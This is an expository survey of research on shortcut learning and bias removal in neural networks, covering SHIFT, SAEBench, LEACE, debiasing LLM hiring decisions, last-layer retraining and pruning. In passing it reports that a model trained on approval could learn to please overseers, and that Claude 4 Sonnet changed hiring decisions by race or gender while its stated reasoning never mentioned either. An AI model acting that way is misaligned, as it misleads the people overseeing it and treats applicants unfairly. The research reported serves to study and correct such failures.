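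One study tested whether networks use traces of JPEG settings by comparing each test picture with labelled ones and assigning it the class of the nearest matches. In one condition, only the labelled pictures of the right class had the same JPEG settings as the test picture. In the other, only the pictures of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much the traces interfere with matching pictures by content.

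They then deliberately strengthened the correlation by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varying the share of pictures that followed the assignment. The stronger the correlation, the more the traces interfered with the network. The network also became better at detecting other traces, such as resizing and camera make, so it seems to have learned to use low-level traces in general. With the natural correlations in ImageNet the effect was mild, but it was larger in networks trained on the bigger version of ImageNet, where the correlation is stronger.

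Networks can be made less sensitive to the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pictures without a complete list of them. Random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey during training cut the sensitivity by a large factor, and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. For networks already trained, Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer and trained it to hide the JPEG settings while changing the activations as little as possible. This also made the networks less sensitive to traces of resizing and of the camera. However, networks that are sensitive to the traces are better at detecting AI-generated pictures.

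### How many shortcuts remain

Case studies can't establish how many shortcuts a network still has, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. An earlier group searched ImageNet with looser criteria and counted 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues found. That search still missed the hummingbird feeder, the graffiti on freight cars and the eucalyptus plants behind koalas. Neuhaus and colleagues examined ten directions per class in a network with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer, and they looked only for cues strong enough to trigger the class prediction on their own.

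The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many corrections require knowing the shortcut beforehand. A good result after such a correction therefore applies only to the cues somebody has found and tested. Even the camera traces were found only because some image files record the camera settings. Only about 40 million of the roughly two billion images in Re-LAION-2B include these records.

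## Experiments on language models: removing gender and other unwanted signals

Most corrections to image classifiers relied on images that were exceptions to the spurious correlation, such as waterbirds on land, or on someone who already knew which shortcut the classifier used. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues tried to correct a text classifier whose training data contained no such exceptions.

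### A shortcut with no exceptions

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The task was to distinguish professors from nurses. The classifier was trained only on an ambiguous set from this collection, in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. It was tested on a balanced set from the same collection, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

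When balanced data exist, an engineer can fix a shortcut by giving the rare groups more weight in training, retraining the last layer on a balanced sample, or comparing male nurses with female nurses to find a direction for gender alone. None of these methods works on the ambiguous set, because "answer nurse if the person is a woman" and "answer nurse if the person works in nursing" give the same answer for every biography in it. An engineer cannot use the labels to tell the two rules apart, so choosing the second requires knowledge from outside the data.

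Marks and colleagues argue that such data are plausible. Each class may come from a different source, as when scans of sick patients come from one hospital and scans of healthy patients from another. They also mention the worry that a language model trained on human approval could learn to please its overseers instead of doing what they want, because both would earn the same reward in training.

### How SHIFT works

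Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), gets the outside knowledge from a person who reads descriptions of features. It has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers on the ambiguous set.
2. Have a person look at each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
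4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous set with those features still switched off.

The first step requires estimating how much the loss would rise without each feature. Ablating tens of thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Marks and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by the slope of the loss, as the Taylor score does in pruning. For greater accuracy, they averaged the slope over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. They then summed each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the features whose average exceeded a threshold.

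They did this for Pythia-70M and for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, using SAEs at many places in each model. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They judged each feature by reading the passages that activated it most in a large collection of text, and the words it made more likely. They marked 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features as irrelevant. Many of these made words associated with women more likely.

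### What the edit achieved

The table gives percentages on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender (nurse for a woman, professor for a man), so 50 is ideal.

| Version | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
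| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Best neurons ablated | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Best features ablated | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers came close to the ones trained on balanced data, although the retraining used only the ambiguous biographies.

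The two accuracies together show how far the original classifier relied on gender. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

profession = (a + c)/2 and gender = (a + 1 − c)/2

For the original Pythia classifier, this gives a = 99.3 per cent and c = 24.5 per cent. When profession and gender implied different labels, the classifier's prediction matched gender about three-quarters of the time.

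The same equations help explain the edited Gemma classifier's results before retraining. It hardly used gender any more (a = 77.5, c = 74.5), yet its worst-group accuracy was only 50. If one of the two groups averaged in c scored 50, the other must have scored 99. Most likely, the classifier predicted one profession far too often, for men and women alike. Ablation had shifted the scores, and retraining could correct that shift without using gender.

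Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons, because they found essentially none of the neurons interpretable and had no basis for choosing between them. They instead used the balanced set to choose the 55 or 43 neurons that contributed most to gender, which gave neurons an unfair advantage. On Gemma, this made the classifier perform worse on its worst group. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for recognising the profession.

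The row "Best features ablated" gives the result of choosing features in the same automatic way. On Pythia, human judgement gave a higher worst-group accuracy than automatic selection (76.0 against 62.9 per cent), even though the person never saw the balanced set. On Gemma, human judgement did somewhat worse.

Concept bottleneck probing, which adapts concept bottleneck models from images to text, also works without balanced data. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.7 per cent on Pythia and 86.7 per cent on Gemma. SHIFT scored about six points higher on Gemma, entirely because of its retraining step.

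### From a human judge to an automatic score

Reading dozens of features takes too long when comparing hundreds of SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, the model received the five passages that activated it most and the words it promoted, then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or profession. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

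They also tried a version with no judge. It trains a simple linear classifier to predict gender and scores each feature by

(d · p) × (average strength for women − average strength for men)

where d is the feature's direction and p is the direction the gender classifier uses. A feature that is equally active for both genders scores zero. The method then ablates the top features, whatever they mean. Results with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter added little.

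*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, adopted the version without a judge. Its spurious correlation removal score is the accuracy gained by ablation divided by the accuracy that ideal training would gain, which is the same form as the fraction that Dhimoila and colleagues planned to use on Waterbirds. By this measure, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma. The spurious signal is gender in four pairs of professions, and the reviewer's sentiment in four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. The benchmark ablates between 5 and 500 features from a single SAE, and the main results use 20.

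The change makes the test fast, at about six minutes per SAE after some preparation. But SHIFT tests whether a person can recognise an unwanted signal among the features, whereas here the signal to remove is given in advance, and the score measures how neatly the SAE has separated it from everything else.

Most kinds of SAE scored worse as their dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits a broad concept such as gender into many narrow features, so ablating a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. However, scores still declined when they varied the number of features ablated. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and detailed features together in nested dictionaries, was the exception. It did best on Gemma-2-2B, though not on the smaller Pythia-160M.

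### How much recent autoencoders gain

Another possible obstacle is feature absorption. An SAE feature for words starting with S may not activate on some of those words because a more specific feature already represents them. If a feature for women did not activate whenever a feature for actresses did, ablating the feature for women would leave gender information in the model's representations of actresses' biographies.

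In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by replacing 30 per cent of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "...". This breaks up words that usually occur together, so the SAE gains less from merging a general feature into a specific one. The table shows the removal score, multiplied by 100, for Matryoshka SAEs trained without and with masking.

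| Active features per token | Pythia-160M, without | With masking | Gemma-2-2B, without | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| 40 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 28.5 | 32.8 |

Masking clearly helped in four of the eight comparisons and made little difference in the others. Even the best SAE closed only a third of the gap to ideal training. *Aligned Training* (2026), a different change to how SAEs learn, also raised the score on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity, and on Gemma-2-2B when more than about 110 features were active.

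Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the score is noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds. On the table's scale, two single measurements had to differ by at least 3.1 points to be reliably different when the test ablated 10 features, and by at least 8.6 points when it ablated 500. All four of masking's clear gains exceed 3.1 points, but only one exceeds 8.6. These thresholds also don't account for random variation between SAE training runs. When Chanin trained four similar kinds of SAE three times each, a different kind scored best each time on the tests that ablated 5 or 10 features.

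Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, also found a more basic fault in the score. For artificial data built from known features, it is possible to construct a perfect dictionary. With 10 features ablated, this dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, possibly because it needs only one feature for the spurious signal, so the other nine ablations can only do harm. With 500 features ablated, better SAEs tended to score worse (correlation −0.64), and on a real language model the score fell as SAE training went on. Chanin advises against using the score at all. This doesn't affect SHIFT's own results, which are measured by accuracy for each group.

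### Erasing a concept that somebody has labelled

An engineer who has labels for the unwanted concept can remove it without an SAE. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction it uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier can predict the concept. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round may remove useful information too.

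Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do it in one step. They proved that a linear classifier can't predict a concept better than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any of the usual (convex) loss functions. LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change:

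r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations, W rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions without correlating, P projects onto the directions that then correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, such as the two genders in the biographies, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ is the table of covariances.

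Suppose there are two neurons, and women's and men's biographies differ on average only in neuron 1. Both neurons have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Ordinary projection along δ would set neuron 1 to 0 for everyone. LEACE sets it to the best linear guess from neuron 2, so activations of (2, 1) become (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 1). This guess has the same average for women and men because neuron 2 does. The average squared change is 0.75 with LEACE, compared with 1 for ordinary projection. The two methods give the same result when the activations have equal variance in all directions and are uncorrelated, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a concept direction is then a special case of LEACE.

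To remove information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, an early language model, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative projection deleted 360. Even after those twenty rounds, a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. Because LEACE does so little damage, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer in turn, whereas doing the same with iterative projection would turn the model's output into gibberish.

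They also tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, using BERT's final activations as input to a profession classifier. For each profession, they compared the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly with the share of men, then combined the gaps across professions.

| Version | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

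Erasure more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations recovered some accuracy but also reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though gender was no longer linearly predictable in the sense of the theorem.

### Why erased information can still leak

The theorem equalises averages over everyone, and people of different genders can still differ within a profession. Suppose one activation records profession (1 for nurses, −1 for professors) and another records gender (1 for women, −1 for men). Half the people are women, 90 per cent of the women are nurses and 90 per cent of the men are professors. Applying the formula gives:

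| Group | Share of people | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Male nurses | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) |
| Female professors | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) |
| Male professors | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) |

The average activation is now 0 for both women and men, as the theorem requires. But among nurses, the remaining activation still separates women from men perfectly. A profession classifier with a threshold of 0 labels everyone in this example correctly, though a little noise would cause far more mistakes for female nurses than for male ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies this kind of remaining gender information and distinguishes between women and men having equal averages overall and having equal averages within each class of the task.

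The example also shows that the guarantee is narrow, because the activation still contains information about gender. Guessing "woman" whenever the activation is above 0 would be right 90 per cent of the time, though ordinary training would not find this rule because ignoring the activation gives the lowest loss. A nonlinear classifier, like those that sometimes recovered erased backgrounds in Fel and colleagues' experiments, can avoid mistakes entirely by learning that 0.2 and −1.8 mean a woman while 1.8 and −0.2 mean a man. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

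LEACE would fail completely on the ambiguous set, which contains only female nurses and male professors. The average difference between women and men in this set is also the difference between nurses and professors. Erasing it would turn both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), removing the information about profession along with the information about gender.

### Race and gender in job applications

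Many unwanted signals are already known, and a simple direction may be all an engineer needs to remove them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that decide whether a job applicant should get an interview. They used real CVs from information technology and changed only the name, to make the same CV seem to come from a Black or a White applicant, or from a woman or a man. Every prompt also used one of four wordings to tell the model not to discriminate.

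In a simple version of the task, these instructions worked and the interview rates hardly differed. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, including in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The differences consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

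The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

To remove the bias from the inside, Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of artificial texts about people of known race and gender. At each layer they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, divided each entry by how much that activation normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave one direction u for race and one for gender. While the model ran, they changed its activations v at every token and layer to

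v′ = v − Σ (v·u − b)u

where the sum runs over the two directions. This is projection as before, except that the fixed value b is halfway between the two groups' averages, so the model treats everyone as neither one nor the other. The choice matters. Setting the component to zero worked on two of the models in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

They could only edit models whose weights are public. In four of these, the edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. For example, with the description of Meta in the prompt, Mistral Small had favoured Black applicants by 11 points, and the edit brought this close to zero. The edit also worked when the applicant's name didn't signal race but the CV listed an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black,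 instead of Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from texts that signalled race through names or explicit statements, so they evidently captured something more general than those signals.

The cost in general ability varied. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Points lost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
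| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Neither figure measures whether the edited models still picked the best applicants. The experiments also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts had no detailed job description.

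Still, this is stronger evidence for practical use than a result on a single dataset, because the directions came from one kind of text and worked on another. Karvonen and Marks contrast it with work from the same year by Nguyen and Tan, who learned a set of race directions in two smaller models. Their method roughly halved the bias but transferred poorly between prompts.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

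The hiring experiment did not need an SAE, although Marks had led the work on SHIFT. Several groups have since compared SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks, and the simple methods have often performed better.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. According to Narayanaswamy and colleagues, classifiers the team had trained on SAE features for a safety-related task did worse on new kinds of data than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In Narayanaswamy and colleagues' own experiments, masking narrowed this gap by 1.5 points on Pythia-160M and 2.4 on Gemma-2-2B, but did not close it. According to Chanin, Kantamneni and colleagues had similarly found that SAE-based classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, when some labels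 were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering, which means making a model's output express a chosen concept. Steering with SAE features did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. It also did worse than steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which is essentially the kind of direction that Karvonen and Marks used. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings for Gemma-2-9B and text from several Stack Exchange forums.

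SAEs are also unstable. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30 per cent of features recur when one retrains an SAE from a different random start. Two engineers who applied SHIFT to the same model could therefore see different lists of features and might remove different things.

### Signals that nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons tested the wrong use. Training a classifier for a concept, computing a difference of averages and applying LEACE all require someone to first name the concept and collect labelled examples of it. A method that uses those labels directly ought to beat an SAE, which learned its dictionary without them. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where researchers cannot say in advance what the model has picked up. In those cases, the SAE supplies a list of candidates, and a person only has to recognise an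 unwanted one.

The professor and nurse experiment partly supports this reply. The method used no labels that separated gender from profession, yet after retraining, it nearly matched a classifier trained with such labels. A method that relied only on labels could not have done this on the ambiguous set. The negative results on classification and steering do not count against this finding, because the concept in those tasks was known from the start.

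But the people who judged the features knew that the signal was gender, because they had built the ambiguous set around it, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of words. The automatic versions are even further from testing an unknown signal, since the language model received "gender" as a category to rate and SAEBench trains a classifier on gender labels. A subtler signal, such as the habits of one group of annotators, might be spread over features that look harmless individually, or might lie in the part of the activations that the SAE does not reproduce. To test the reply properly, researchers would have to plant a signal and give the features to judges who did not know what it was.

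## Retraining experiments: what a network needs after pruning or editing

After Marks and colleagues ablated the gender features in the Gemma profession classifier, the classifier still did badly on its worst group until they retrained it. Pruned networks often need a similar repair, which can range from applying a formula once to the remaining weights to retraining the whole network. More training usually recovers more accuracy, but it also gives the network more opportunity to relearn what the engineer removed.

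### Correcting the remaining weights with a formula

Large language models tolerate little crude pruning if nothing is done afterwards. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) deleted the smallest weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. The model kept its accuracy only until about 10 per cent of its weights were deleted, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 30 per cent.

A better score for choosing the weights helps, but so does adjusting the weights that survive. Hassibi and Stork worked out how to do this in 1993, in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. If the loss is quadratic and the network is at its minimum, the best adjustment after deleting weight m, and the resulting error, are

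δ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · (column m of H⁻¹)

error = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

Frantar and Alistarh apply this to one layer at a time, minimizing the squared change in the layer's outputs. The table H then depends only on the layer's inputs. Entry (i, j) is the product of inputs i and j, summed or averaged over the reference samples.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights of 1. Each input has an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. H⁻¹ then has 2.78 on its diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere. Deleting the first weight gives δ = (−1, 0.8), which raises the second weight from 1 to 1.8. The average squared error in the output is 0.36, compared with 1 without that adjustment. If the neuron also had a third input, unrelated to the other two, with a weight of 0.7, deleting that weight would cause an error of 0.49, because adjusting the other weights could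 not compensate for it. Optimal Brain Surgeon would therefore delete one of the larger weights first, whereas magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage would start with the 0.7 weight.

The exact correction is too slow for large models because each neuron loses a different set of weights and so needs its own inverse matrix. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusting only the weights that come later in that order. All the neurons in a layer can then share one series of inverses, which makes the calculation thousands of times faster for a layer with thousands of inputs. It uses the error formula to choose which weights to delete, one block of 128 inputs at a time, so that each block's choices take earlier adjustments into account.

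With this correction, Frantar and Alistarh removed up to 60 per cent of the weights of OPT-175B, more than 100 billion of them, with a negligible rise in perplexity. The pruning took less than four and a half hours on a single graphics card. The method needs some text to run through the model, but no labels and no gradients through the whole network. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones at the same level of pruning. However, Mishra's experiments with reasoning models are a reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

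The correction could also preserve a shortcut that an engineer wants to remove. If the first input in the example responded to water and the second to reeds, deleting the water weight would nearly double the weight on reeds, because the formula is designed to keep the output close to the original. Projective ClArC also changes weights by a formula, without training, but it is meant to change the output.

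### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave a network's features alone and replace only the layer that weighs them up:

1. Train the network normally on the correlated data.
2. Take a separate set of examples labelled with both the class and the spurious attribute, and keep equal numbers from every group.
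3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to the network's activations on these examples.

A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 activations to its final layer. With two classes, the new layer has 2 × 2,048 weights and two biases, or 4,098 of the network's roughly 23.5 million parameters. The balanced set for Waterbirds had only about 500 pictures. With far more activations than pictures, a new layer can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so Kirichenko and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They also averaged ten fits on different balanced samples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9 per cent with the penalty and 87.7 per cent without it.

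The table includes two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after | Worst group, Group DRO |
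|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network with extra emphasis on whichever group is performing worst, and needs group labels for all the training data. Last-layer retraining scored within three points of Group DRO or beat it, using group labels only for the smaller separate set.

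### Why a new last layer can be enough

The method works if the network has already learned the right feature but gives it too little weight. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures that follow the pattern | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
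|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without exceptions recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them in its answers. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Because the background doesn't predict the label in balanced data, a new layer fitted to that data gives it little weight. The network's answer then depends less on the background feature, although the feature remains in the activations.

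The right feature is sometimes less well preserved. In another test, a small network had to recognise handwritten digits whose colour predicted the answer. When the colour was right 95 per cent of the time, training a new last layer to reweight the learned features raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8 to 91.6 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent of a network trained without the correlation. When the colour was always right, the new layer raised accuracy from 0 to 77.3 per cent, still 17 points below the network trained without the correlation.

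On Waterbirds, much of the accuracy from last-layer retraining comes from the network's earlier training on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9 per cent, and retraining its last layer raised this only to 53.9 per cent. An ImageNet network with no training on Waterbirds except for a new last layer reached 88.7 per cent. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, too few to learn good bird features from scratch. On CelebA, last-layer retraining reached 85.0 per cent even when the network had started from random weights.

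Retraining more of the network did not help. Using the balanced Waterbirds pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues got 93.1 per cent by refitting the last layer, 90.7 by retraining the last block of layers from scratch, and 35.6 by retraining every layer from scratch. The last figure is low mostly because a large network can learn little from 500 pictures. Fine-tuning all the layers on the same pictures, starting from the ImageNet weights, gave 89.3 per cent.

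The choice of data for training the new layer also matters. Reusing a balanced part of the original training data gave 80.7 per cent on CelebA and 58.0 on CivilComments, compared with 88.3 and 70.1 for separate data. A likely reason is that a network can memorise the exceptions in its training data. The old features then seem to classify those exceptions correctly already, so training the new layer on them changes its weights little. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the rare groups out of the first stage and used them only for the last layer, CelebA rose to 89.0 per cent. If only a few exceptions are available, it may therefore be better to save them for the last layer.

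### What a new last layer leaves behind

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining, including on medical data. They agree that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but found that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Wang and Lu tried to measure how much of a cue's influence remains after correction. They took the difference between the corrected predictions for a picture and for a copy without the cue, then divided it by the same difference for the original classifier. A value of 0 means the cue no longer has any effect. Last-layer retraining scored 0.61 on Waterbirds and 0.68 on UrbanCars, while the unedited classifiers scored around 0.9. Evidence Reset, their own correction at an earlier layer, scored 0.14 and 0.17.

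This supports the suspicion that a network can have good worst-group accuracy and still rely considerably on the background. But the comparison may be unfair to last-layer retraining. Evidence Reset trains specifically to match the prediction for the picture without the cue, so its low score is partly a result of its training objective. A new last layer can also change a prediction's confidence for reasons unrelated to the cue. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, scored 0.64 and 0.70, so the problem is not limited to methods that change only a small part of it.

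A network's reliance on a shortcut is harder to remove when the data contain a second one. On UrbanCars, a single new last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.2 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for an ensemble of last layers designed for several shortcuts.

Some biases depend on more than the last layer's weights. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. A standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4 per cent of pictures where shape and texture conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on ImageNet pictures redrawn to remove their normal textures, which raised the figure to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0 per cent to 65.1 per cent with the retrained last layer and to 60.3 per cent with full training.

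Fine-tuning can also correct earlier layers. Wang and Lu mention recent methods that suppress spurious activations or the image regions that contain a spurious concept. One is the 2026 concept-guided fine-tuning of Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein for vision transformers.

### Fine-tuning the whole network after pruning

After pruning a network, engineers usually fine-tune every remaining weight. If fine-tuning can repair almost any damage, it hardly matters which parts they removed, and computing attribution scores to choose those parts is wasted effort.

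Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, made this objection by removing filters at random as a simple control. They pruned a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet one layer at a time, starting from the last convolutional layer, and fine-tuned it for one pass through the data after each layer. The unpruned network was 69 per cent accurate. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

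| How they chose the filters | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Lowest average activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Most often zero | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| Least varied activation (entropy) | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% |
| Smallest gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only weight magnitude beat random choice at every level, by about two points. The gradient score, the closest of these to an explanation method, did worst. None of the networks recovered fully, and removing half the filters lowered performance by about 10 points even with the best score. The table is therefore better evidence that these scores were poor than that fine-tuning can repair any damage.

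Pruning a network for its eventual task didn't help much either. Mittal and colleagues pruned one network for 52 ImageNet categories matching the objects in another dataset, and a second network for 52 unrelated categories. They built each into an object detector for that dataset. After fine-tuning, the two detectors performed equally well.

In *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) measured the damage from pruning both before and after fine-tuning. They deleted 95.6 per cent of the weights in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then fine-tuned each network for as long as it had originally been trained. The table shows how many percentage points pruning by each score added to the error rate, using the best settings found for each measurement.

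| Score | VGG-11, before fine-tuning | VGG-11, after | ResNet-18, before fine-tuning | ResNet-18, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 56.2 | 0.2 | 74.1 | 0.2 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 18.8 | −0.1 | 49.1 | 0.2 |
| First-order Taylor | 5.9 | −0.3 | 26.8 | 0.1 |
| First and second order | 5.9 | −0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |

The choice of pruning score made a difference of 50 points before fine-tuning but half a point at most afterwards. The gap in training loss between the best and worst scores disappeared after one pass through the data. Across all runs, the rise in loss caused by pruning correlated only weakly with the final error (0.27 for VGG-11 and 0.20 for ResNet-18, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The correlation was stronger, at 0.67, for a small network that classified handwritten digits.

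The choice of weights still mattered, because when Laurent and colleagues deleted the same share at random, fine-tuning failed and both CIFAR-10 networks were wrong 90 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. Mittal and colleagues had removed at most three quarters of the filters. Networks seem to survive random removal while they have spare capacity, though under extreme pruning even a crude score such as weight magnitude is far better than none. But when Laurent and colleagues pruned 98.6 per cent of VGG-11's weights, every score they tried left the network no better than guessing.

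Training a small network from scratch also tests whether it matters which parts are kept. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Liu and colleagues that randomly pruned networks can match the accuracy of intact ones when trained from scratch, particularly when the networks are large. In such cases the surviving weights have no special value, and the pruned network is useful mainly because it is already trained.

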